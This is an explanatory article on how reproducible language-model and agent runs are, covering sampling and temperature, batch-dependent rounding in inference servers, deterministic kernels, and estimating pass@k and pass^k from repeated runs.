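# Reproducibility of language-model tasks: repeating, replaying and forking runs to measure reliability

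## Repeating, replaying and forking a language-model task

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text. People use these models to answer questions, write software and do office work, but a model given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. The reproducibility of a language-model task is how similar the results of repeated attempts are. Researchers study it by repeating the task from the start, replaying a recorded attempt by re-executing it, and forking an attempt by restarting it from partway through.

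A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final result. Results can differ greatly between runs of the same task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of jobs on a desktop computer, ten times. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times (a figure researchers write as pass^10). On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so the result of a single run would have depended partly on luck.

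### How a model produces text

Models work in tokens, short pieces of text. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are roughly 60 to 80 words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word letter takes roughly 400 to 500 picks. Each pick becomes input to all the later ones, so one different token near the start can lead to a different letter.

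Sampling means that the software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities. The temperature controls how random the pick is. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, after the words "The claim is", a model might give "approved" a probability of 0.6, "rejected" 0.3 and "pending" 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At zero the software always picks the most likely token. A related setting, top-p, drops unlikely tokens before the pick. In Google Cloud's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps only the first two.

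Computers usually draw random numbers from a formula that starts at a chosen integer, the seed, and the same seed gives the same series of draws. Temperature zero removes the randomness, while a fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable. In principle either should make the process deterministic, meaning that the same stated inputs always give the same output, but neither is guaranteed to do so in practice. Google Cloud describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic" and promises only a best effort with a fixed seed. OpenAI makes the same limited promise and attaches a fingerprint to each response so that developers can see when its server configuration has changed, which may happen a few times a year. Microsoft warns that outputs still vary fairly often when seed and fingerprint both match, and that longer outputs generally vary more.

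Developers can no longer set the temperature on many of the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove temperature and top-p from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells them to omit both settings. For an earlier model in that family, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed. Google has deprecated the same settings for its newest Flash models, and according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores custom values. A program can therefore request temperature zero, get no error, and log a setting that had no effect. Similarly, the logs in Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had omitted the setting.

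### The agent loop and an expense claim

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and using their results to choose its next step. The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the scaffold, runs the tools. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold stops the run. The run's trajectory is the ordered record of its prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results.

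An expense claim makes a convenient example. An employee takes a client to dinner, pays €92 for the two of them, and writes "with client" on the receipt by hand. Company policy allows €60 a head for meals with clients and €40 a head for meals among staff. A workflow of five steps handles the claim:

| Step | Who does it | Task | Result in a correct run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model | Read the receipt | Client meal, two people, €92 |
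| 2 | Tool | Look up the policy for that kind of expense | Up to €60 a head |
| 3 | Model | Decide what to pay | Pay €92 |
| 4 | Tool | Post the payment | €92 paid |
| 5 | Model | Write the notice to the employee | A short message confirming €92 |

Steps 1, 3 and 5 are model steps. The language model generates their results, which may differ each time. Steps 2 and 4 are tool steps, which ordinary software carries out. A tool step repeats exactly only if its inputs and the state of the outside world are the same.

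Suppose that in one run the model misses the handwritten note and reports a staff meal. The lookup returns the staff rule, the decision step caps the claim at €80, the payment tool pays €80, and the notice cites the limit. The employee receives €12 too little, even though every step after the first handled its input correctly.

The scaffold fixes the order of the steps in this workflow. In many agents, the model instead chooses each call as it goes, so both the steps and the result can vary between runs. One run might look up the policy twice, while another might check the employee's earlier claims.

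### Where the variation comes from

Random sampling is the most familiar source of variation between runs. If the model gives "client" a probability of 0.8 and "staff" 0.2 when it names the kind of meal, then at temperature 1 about one run in five will wrongly choose "staff", even though the receipt, prompt and model are unchanged.

The computation and the service behind the model also add variation. Computer arithmetic rounds its results, and the rounding can depend on how a server groups requests, so the same request can give slightly different token probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is picked, even at temperature zero. A provider may also change its servers or be slow on a given day. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gave each query 120 seconds and counted a timeout as a wrong answer. This fairly reflects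 what a user would experience, but it means that a run that would have succeeded can be marked wrong because the server was busy.

The remaining source of differences between runs is the outside world, which the tools read and change. Someone may edit the policy between Monday's run and Tuesday's. The payment step also changes the world. After the first run, the ledger already holds the payment, so a second run of the same claim will either pay the employee twice or trigger a check against duplicates. Much smaller differences can matter too. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared three runs on an unaltered desktop with a set in which two of the three runs had cosmetic changes to the screen. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's barely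 changed.

Mustahsan and colleagues also list the task's wording and the scoring method as sources of variation. Ambiguous wording causes variation mostly through sampling. If the policy does not say whether a prospective customer is a client, the model assigns probability to both readings, and different runs settle on different ones. Scoring matters most when a second model grades the result, as in their experiments, because grading is then another model step and the score can change even when the agent's behavior does not. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system.

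### Rerun, replay and fork

A live rerun repeats the task with new model outputs and tool results. Engineers can use live reruns to estimate how often the workflow succeeds. If an engineer runs the dinner claim 100 times against a test ledger, resetting the ledger each time, and 76 of the runs pay €92, the estimated success rate is 76% under those conditions. This figure combines the effects of everything that varied during the test, so the engineer cannot use it to explain why the other 24 runs failed.

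A replay re-executes a recorded run, using some or all of the recorded results instead of new ones, to show what happened in that run. If every result comes from the record, the failed run repeats exactly, including "staff meal", the €40 rule and the €80 payment. The engineer can stop and inspect each step without moving any money. Such a replay can't measure the success rate, because a hundred replays of one run give the same outcome a hundred times. Jarmak makes the corresponding point about coding agents, that the record of a run whose tests passed may not establish whether another run would produce the same result.

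Replays can also be partial. To freeze a step is to hold it fixed while the rest of the run executes afresh, and a common choice is to freeze the tool results and let the model steps vary. Khatchadourian points out a difficulty with this. A stored list of responses is not enough once the agent asks different questions. The record of the failed expense run holds only the rule for staff meals, so if a fresh step 1 reads the receipt correctly, step 2 will ask for a rule that the record lacks. The replay software then needs a policy for unmatched calls, such as halting or querying the real database. (Khatchadourian uses "replay" more loosely, for any repeated execution under a stated configuration that someone then compares with earlier records, so his term takes in live reruns as well.)

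A fork starts new continuations from an intermediate point of a run and keeps everything before that point, the prefix, unchanged. Engineers can use forks to find where a run's outcome was settled. Suppose the engineer takes the €80 run, keeps step 1, and reruns the later steps twenty times. All twenty forks pay €80. Forks of a run that read the receipt correctly pay €92 19 times out of 20. Misreading the receipt therefore accounts for most of the failures, and something later accounts for the rest.

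Let V(t) be the probability that a run ends in success, given its first t steps. V(0) is the overall success rate, which live reruns estimate, and for the five-step claim V(5) is either 0 or 1. Forks estimate the values in between. In the €80 run, V falls from 0.76 to 0 at step 1 and stays there. In a run where the model reads the receipt correctly, V first rises to 0.95, but if the model then misapplies the limit, V falls to 0 at step 3. The model reads the receipt correctly in 80% of runs, and 95% of those succeed, which gives the overall rate of 0.76.

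Forking a run after step 4 requires restoring the ledger to its state at that point, as well as copying the conversation. Some services also restrict what a developer can do with the conversation up to the fork. With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic ties each block of the model's reasoning to the exact system prompt, tools and messages that came before it. A developer can continue from an unaltered conversation, but changing an earlier message and sending back the reasoning that followed it produces an error by default.

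### Determinism and reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system completes a task over repeated attempts under stated conditions. Determinism requires only that the output repeat, even if it is wrong. If the model missed the handwritten note every time, the workflow would be deterministic, but it would wrongly pay €80 on this claim in every run.

Some measures of consistency give such a system the highest possible score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when half succeed. The dinner claim, with p at 0.76, scores about 0.27, well below a workflow that always underpays. They designed the score this way to measure consistency separately from capability, so it should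 always be read alongside the success rate. They also use "reliability" in a wider sense that adds robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and limits on harm.

Repeated runs can agree even when the model has not done the work the task requires. Khatchadourian ran IBM's Granite 3.3 model, as a text-only baseline, eight times on each of 50 invented compliance alerts. For each alert, the recorded decision was the same in all eight runs, but the model did not call a tool in any of the 400 runs, although the task was to investigate. The software also recorded "investigate" by default when it could not find a valid decision in the model's output, so some of the agreement may come from outputs that contained no decision.

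Repeating a task gives some information about whether the answers are correct. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs, reports 82 to 87% accuracy, depending on the model, on tasks where an agent followed at most two distinct sequences of actions. Accuracy was 41 to 65% on tasks where it followed four or more. The gap is partly due to difficulty, since hard questions produce both more variation and more mistakes. Among the easy questions, the gap shrank to almost nothing for Claude. Even on the tasks with the least variation, 13 to 18% of the answers were wrong.

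Variation between runs is often harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), the final text matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool calls were identical, and differences in how agents phrased a search or formatted a date did not predict failure. In Khatchadourian's data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of the cases but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Whether variation matters depends on the task. Twenty differently worded notices to the employee would all be acceptable, but two different payments for the same dinner would not.

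Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models' token choices by running them at temperature zero, on software that also keeps the grouping of requests from affecting the arithmetic. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. A plausible reason for the split is that always taking the most likely token helps when the most likely path is right but repeats the mistake when it is wrong. The runs still differed. The Qwen model succeeded in 29.3% of single runs, a figure that would have equalled the 16.6% if each task had always come out the same way. Something other than token sampling still varied between runs, most probably the desktop itself.

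## Why identical requests give different outputs, and how to prevent it

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice between tokens, but the same request can still produce different outputs. A model computes its token probabilities from billions of additions and multiplications, and the results depend slightly on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests are running at the same time.

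### From a rounding error to a different text

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, equivalent to fewer than three decimal digits. Formats with more digits have smaller rounding errors, but the order still matters. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and got 102 different sums.

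The order changes because servers group requests into batches. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic, is more efficient when it works on many requests at once. Each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, runs as a small program called a kernel, which divides the work among the chip's cores. The fastest way to divide it depends on the batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. When one request runs alone, the kernel splits the sum between two cores to keep both busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests run together, each core has whole requests to work on, and the kernel adds the numbers from left to right. The two sums can round differently. Servers also add new requests and remove finished ones between tokens, so the batch size can change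 many times while a model writes one answer.

When rounding changes a sum, it slightly changes the tokens' scores, which determine their probabilities. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. If rounding changes d by a small amount δ, then p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.04, p changes by about 0.01 when it is 0.5, but by only about 0.0004 when it is 0.99. Rounding therefore matters mostly when no token is much more likely than the others.

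Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern by measuring token probabilities directly. They gave ten exam questions to four open-weight models, mixing them with other questions in batches of 2 to 16. They repeated each setting 50 times on four kinds of chip and compared the runs until any text diverged. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across models and chips, so a model should be less affected if its token probabilities are usually near 0 or 1, or if its answers are short. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate how much a model would be affected from the token probabilities of a single run.

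At temperature zero, a changed probability affects the output only if it changes which token is most likely. If the model reading the dinner receipt gives "client" a probability of 0.8 and "staff" 0.2, rounding will not reverse their order, but it can if a smudged note leaves them at 0.501 and 0.499. At higher temperatures, rounding can change the output even with a fixed seed. Suppose the seed produces a draw of 0.7995, and the software picks "client" for any draw below that token's probability. It then picks "client" when the probability is 0.800 and "staff" when it is 0.799.

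One changed token usually changes the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer 350 requests one at a time, then again in changing batches, with 512 tokens per answer. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched in full. After the first difference, most pairs of answers had almost no further run of matching tokens.

### Batch size or concurrent threads

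Thinking Machines Lab rejects the more familiar explanation that concurrency causes the variation in text generation. According to that explanation, a GPU's cores work at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order, so the order of the additions varies too. Multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a GPU should then give varying results, but in Horace He's test, all 1,000 repetitions agreed to the last bit.

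The order in which cores finish affects the result only if the kernel uses atomic additions, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The forward pass, the computation that produces the next token, normally contains none, because a batch usually has enough separate sums for each core to have its own. Where several cores do share a sum, modern kernels combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. Gond and colleagues also report that kernels in the forward pass do not use atomic additions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) still gives the older explanation, listing atomic operations as a source of variation in open-weight models at temperature zero. In training, however, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of open-weight models, traces nondeterminism mainly to atomic additions in the backward pass, which works out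 how to adjust the model's weights.

A server can therefore be deterministic as a whole and still give a user different outputs for the same request. It produces the same outputs when it receives exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what the others send. This can also happen on processors other than GPUs, because servers that use them also change their batch sizes with the load.

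He tested the batch explanation by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. This produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". At least 72 of the 80 texts therefore came from the Queens answers, which diverged later. With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The cores were still working concurrently, so this is strong evidence that batch size, not concurrency, caused the variation.

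Other changes to the system can alter the arithmetic. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, varied the number of GPUs, the type of GPU and the batch size, with the model always picking the most likely token. In bfloat16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models write long working before they answer, so an early rounding difference can affect more text. Their remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in 32. This uses less memory than storing everything in 32 bits and makes rounding less likely to change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked, but the order of the additions can still vary.

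### Repeatability on hosted services

People who use a model through a company's service can't control the batch or the hardware. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) measured how much final answers varied under these conditions. Thirty-eight models attempted four versions of each of 60 graduate economics problems, with five runs per version at a requested temperature of zero. Akimitsu scored consistency as (5 − a)/5, where a is the number of times the answer changed over the five runs. The average score was between 0.86 and 0.88, depending on the version, or roughly two changes for every three sets of five runs. In a pilot, DeepSeek R1 changed its answer on about one problem in five.

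Rounding explains only part of this, because some of the models never ran at temperature zero. DeepSeek's documentation says that setting a temperature for its reasoning model has no effect and causes no error. When Akimitsu sent R1 the same request twice, it reached the same correct answer through different working, and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%. OpenAI's reasoning models do not support setting a temperature either. Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5 through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to model hosts, and received a normal answer. Such a request fails when sent directly to OpenAI. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores the temperature.

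One service can therefore reject a setting that another accepts without reporting whether it was applied. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 on Amazon's Bedrock service rejected any request that included a temperature, according to *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026). Six other models, on Google's and Microsoft's services, accepted a temperature of zero that November, but this doesn't show that the setting took effect. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 from every model. Two of OpenAI's models accept only 1.0, and the developer of Kimi K2.5 documents its temperature as fixed, but the gateway did not report what value it had applied.

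A measurement can be repeatable even when the temperature can't be controlled. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) looked for the length at which each of 205 models loses count of a row of identical items. For nine models with no temperature setting, the measurement near that length was repeated five times, and the standard deviation was between 0.7% and 6% of the length.

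Setting a seed does not guarantee identical outputs. At temperature zero there is no random sampling, so a seed has no effect, and the three seeds in *The Deterministic Horizon* only labelled three runs. Above zero, a seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities, which is consistent with OpenAI and Google Cloud promising only a best effort at reproducibility. Developers may also have reasons to avoid low temperatures. Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 for its Gemini 3 models and warns that lower values may harm performance on complex tasks.

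Identical requests may go to different hosts. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests for a model over several companies, which set different limits on response length. When Akimitsu checked, one host of DeepSeek R1 stopped at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000, so a long chain of reasoning could finish on one host but be cut off on the other. Akimitsu excluded low-limit hosts for twelve models and retried any response that stopped early.

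Running a model locally removes other users' requests, but its outputs may still vary. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. The number of different texts divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for a local Llama model. If every run of a prompt had produced the same text, the ratio would have been 0.05 or less. The local model handled one request at a time, so batching can't explain its variation, and Nicholson does not identify the cause.

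### Kernels that ignore the batch size

A server could avoid the problem by processing one request at a time, but it would be far slower. Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the kernels to be batch-invariant, so that a request gets the same result whatever the batch size. Only the three kinds of operation that add numbers together need this change, because the others treat each number separately.

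Normalization divides the numbers that represent a token by their root mean square, which requires summing their squares. Assigning each token to a single core keeps the order of addition fixed. When there are fewer tokens than cores, a standard kernel splits each sum to use the idle cores, which changes the order. The simplest fix is never to split a sum. This leaves some cores idle on small batches, but those batches finish quickly anyway.

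In matrix multiplication, every output number is a sum of products. Kernels compute the output in rectangular tiles, each on one core. For small batches, they may split the sums between cores or switch to hardware instructions that handle smaller tiles, and either can change the order of addition. The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch. He reported a loss of speed of about 20% compared with NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues found a much larger gap on matrices from Llama-3.1-8B, where the same kernels peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard ones.

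Attention, the operation that draws on earlier tokens to process the current one, is the hardest of the three. The server caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the order of addition can depend on how much of the text is already cached. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, so the sums differ. He's version first adds the new tokens to the cache, so the kernel always processes one continuous sequence. The problem is particularly relevant to agents because the scaffold sends back the whole conversation at every step, and the server may have the earlier part in its cache in one run but need to recompute it in another.

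Attention over a long text also needs several cores for each request, so the kernel splits the text into pieces. Standard kernels use more or fewer pieces depending on how many cores are free, for example cutting 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece instead. With a size of 256, it cuts the same text into three full pieces and one of 232, however busy the server is.

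These restrictions cost speed. He timed 1,000 short answers from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The standard version took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version 55. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, which is 62% more time than the standard version, or about 38% fewer answers per second. Later tests of vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, found larger slowdowns:

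| Test | Standard kernels | Batch-invariant kernels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab, vLLM: time for 1,000 short answers | 26 s | 42 s |
| Gond and colleagues, SGLang: speed with 11 requests running | 931 tokens/s | 415 tokens/s |
| Zhao and colleagues, vLLM: time to generate one token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |

In the SGLang test, only one of the eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, but all eleven slowed down because they shared a batch. Across eight larger workloads, Gond and colleagues measured throughput losses of 24 to 36% in SGLang, and Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% in vLLM. The tests used different models and workloads, so they do not show which program is faster.

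Both programs now offer batch invariance as an option. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's version is still in beta and runs on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips. The developers have checked it on models including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. It works both at temperature zero and when sampling with a seed. When several GPUs share a model, vLLM also fixes the order in which they combine their results, although this does not yet work for some unusual model sizes.

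DeepSeek's engineers reduced the overhead by writing two attention kernels that add in the same order. One keeps each sequence on a single group of cores, which is efficient while the chip is full. The other spreads a sequence over several groups for the last part of the work, when some groups would otherwise sit idle. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the remaining attention overhead during token generation as negligible, but gives no measurements. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's library with its own and mostly stopped splitting sums. It reports that the new kernels match or beat standard split sums in most major cases, again without figures.

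### Checking afterwards, or keeping the batch size fixed

Most standard kernels already have a weaker property that is easier to use: they give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. LLM-42 and CoRun, built by Gond's and Zhao's teams, use this to make outputs repeatable while keeping most of the fast kernels.

LLM-42 generates tokens in the usual way and checks them afterwards. The server first generates a stretch of, say, 32 tokens in whatever batches are convenient. It then runs the same model over that stretch in a pass of fixed size, so the additions happen in the same order every time. Checking is much faster than generating because the model can process known tokens in parallel. If the two versions match, the server releases the tokens to the user. Otherwise it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the checking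 pass's token at that point, discards the rest and continues. It also replaces the cached results with those from the checking pass, since small differences left in the cache could change a later token.

Longer stretches take less work per token to check, but each disagreement wastes more work. In Gond and colleagues' test, the server had to recompute about 7% of tokens with stretches of 32 and 46% with stretches of 256. They therefore check short stretches from several requests together. LLM-42's main advantage is that requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check. When one request in eleven needed the check, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode and 931 with no guarantee of repeatability.

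CoRun prevents the differences by processing each prompt on its own, then generating tokens in batches of a fixed size (256 in the experiments), with dummy tokens filling any empty places. It also ties the random draws to the request instead of its place in the batch, so the same seed produces the same draws regardless of which other requests are running. On three large models, Zhao and colleagues measured 15 to 324% higher throughput than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The gains were smallest on a workload that ended with a single long answer, because the server then computed 255 dummy tokens for every real one. With only one request running, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the fixed batch size exceeded 64.

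Zhao and colleagues tested whether outputs repeated by running 32 prompts per model, first individually and then in a batch of 32. The text and the probabilities of the chosen tokens matched exactly. Each answer had at most eight tokens, far too few to rely on matching text alone, given that the Feynman answers first diverged at token 103. Comparing probabilities is a much stricter test, because a rounding difference would normally change them long before it changed a word.

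The two teams disagree about how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs a repeatable answer, as in a benchmark run. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The models they tested may explain part of the gap. Gond and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model and never had to recompute more than 11% of tokens in these workloads. Zhao and colleagues saw LLM-42 reject 18% of its tokens on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 24% on a 32-billion one and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so a tiny rounding difference may send a token through different parts and change the result much more. Many of the largest open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4, have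 this design, so checking tokens after they are generated may suit them less well.

### What a repeatable output leaves open

All these methods assume that the rest of the system stays the same. CoRun's guarantee holds for one set of model weights, one type of hardware, one version of the software and a fixed number of GPUs. A newer GPU or an updated kernel may add numbers in a different order. To repeat an output later, an engineer has to preserve the machine's configuration along with the prompt and the seed.

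Users of a hosted service have little control over this. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) dealt with unannounced changes to models and kernels by running the methods it compared on the same day, requesting a fixed model version where the provider offered one, and repeating the work on an open-weight model. Records do not always show which version answered. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) logged 200 identical calls to each of several services, and Mistral's service reported the model only as "mistral-large-latest", a name that can point to a new version at any time.

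Providers also withdraw old model versions. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports a physics test that researchers gave to Google's models at a temperature of 0.7 and later repeated at 1.0. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro by then, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. Any difference between the two models' scores could come from the temperature or from the new model.

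Deterministic inference also covers only the model steps of an agent's run. If a tool returns a different policy, or just a new time stamp, the next prompt is different and the guarantee no longer applies. Even a small change in the input can change the output. When Nicholson replaced words with synonyms at temperature zero, the ratio of different texts to runs rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama.

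A repeatable output is still only one sample of what the model could have produced. Suppose the expense workflow runs on a deterministic server at temperature 1, with the ledger reset before each run. If it pays €80 with seed 7, it will pay €80 every time the engineer uses that seed. To estimate the success rate, the engineer can run the workflow with a hundred different seeds, then reproduce any failure by reusing its seed.

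## Estimating a success rate from repeated runs

To estimate a success rate from live reruns, engineers treat each run of a fixed task as an independent trial that succeeds with probability p. If c of m runs succeed, the natural estimate of p is c/m, which is 0.76 for the dinner claim.

For the same p, all k attempts succeed with probability p^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.76, three attempts at the dinner claim all succeed 44% of the time, and at least one succeeds 98.6% of the time. Benchmarks average these probabilities over many tasks and call the averages pass@1 (one attempt succeeds), pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k attempts succeed).

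The first of the multi-attempt measures, pass@k, comes from research on code generation. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to Codex, an early OpenAI model, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100.

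*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, to measure the reliability of customer service agents. The agent talks to a customer, played by a second language model, and changes orders or flight bookings in a database while following a company policy. Every attempt at a task starts from the same instructions and database, so the variation comes from how the two models word their messages. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

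### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Ten runs of a task contain 120 different groups of three. The estimate of pass^3 for that task is the share of these groups in which all three runs succeeded, and the estimate of pass@3 is the share with at least one success. In general, with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a (zero if b is larger than a), the estimates for one task are:

- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(m, k)
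- pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. For k = 1 both formulas reduce to c/m, so pass@1 is also the mean of the scores from the separate passes through the benchmark, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points out in a study of 60,000 coding-agent runs.

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Any group of k independent runs has a probability p^k of all succeeding, so the expected share of groups in which every run succeeds is also p^k, even though the groups overlap. Both estimates need at least k runs, and extra runs reduce the noise. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, because generating only k and checking whether any passed gave a much noisier result. With 200 runs, C(m, k)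 can have 59 digits, so software multiplies simple fractions instead. For example, with nine successes in ten runs, pass^3 is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 0.70.

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks ten times each:

| Task | Successes in 10 runs | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass@3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| C | 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| D | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
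| E | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The average success rate is not enough to estimate pass^3 or pass@3, because success rates differ between tasks. Here the agent nearly always completes A and B, so it can repeat those successes, and it nearly always fails D and E, so extra attempts help little. Treating every task as having the average rate of 0.50 would give 0.125 for pass^3 and 0.875 for pass@3, both far from the correct estimates. For k = 2, squaring the average success rate underestimates pass^2 by the variance of the success rates between tasks. If the true rates were 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the variance would be 0.164 and pass^2 would be 0.25 + 0.164 = 0.414.

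The *τ-bench* results show the same effect. Raising GPT-4o's 61% success rate to the eighth power gives about 2%, roughly a tenth of the pass^8 that Yao and colleagues report. The 2% estimates how often the agent would complete eight retail tasks picked at random, attempting each once. A company that handles a stream of different requests may care more about that figure than about pass^8, which covers eight attempts at the same request.

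The shortcut also hides a practical difference between agents. One agent might always complete the same half of its tasks and always fail the other half, while another completes each task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.50, but pass^3 is 0.50 for the first and 0.125 for the second. Rabanser and colleagues note that a company can divide the work between people and the first agent, because it knows which tasks that agent fails, but can't do so with the second.

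A smaller error comes from cubing each task's observed success or failure rate and then averaging. In the example, this gives 0.37 instead of 0.36 for pass^3, and 0.63 instead of 0.64 for pass@3. The bias can be large with few runs. For a task with p = 0.5 and three runs, the cube of the observed success rate averages 0.25, twice the true value of 0.125.

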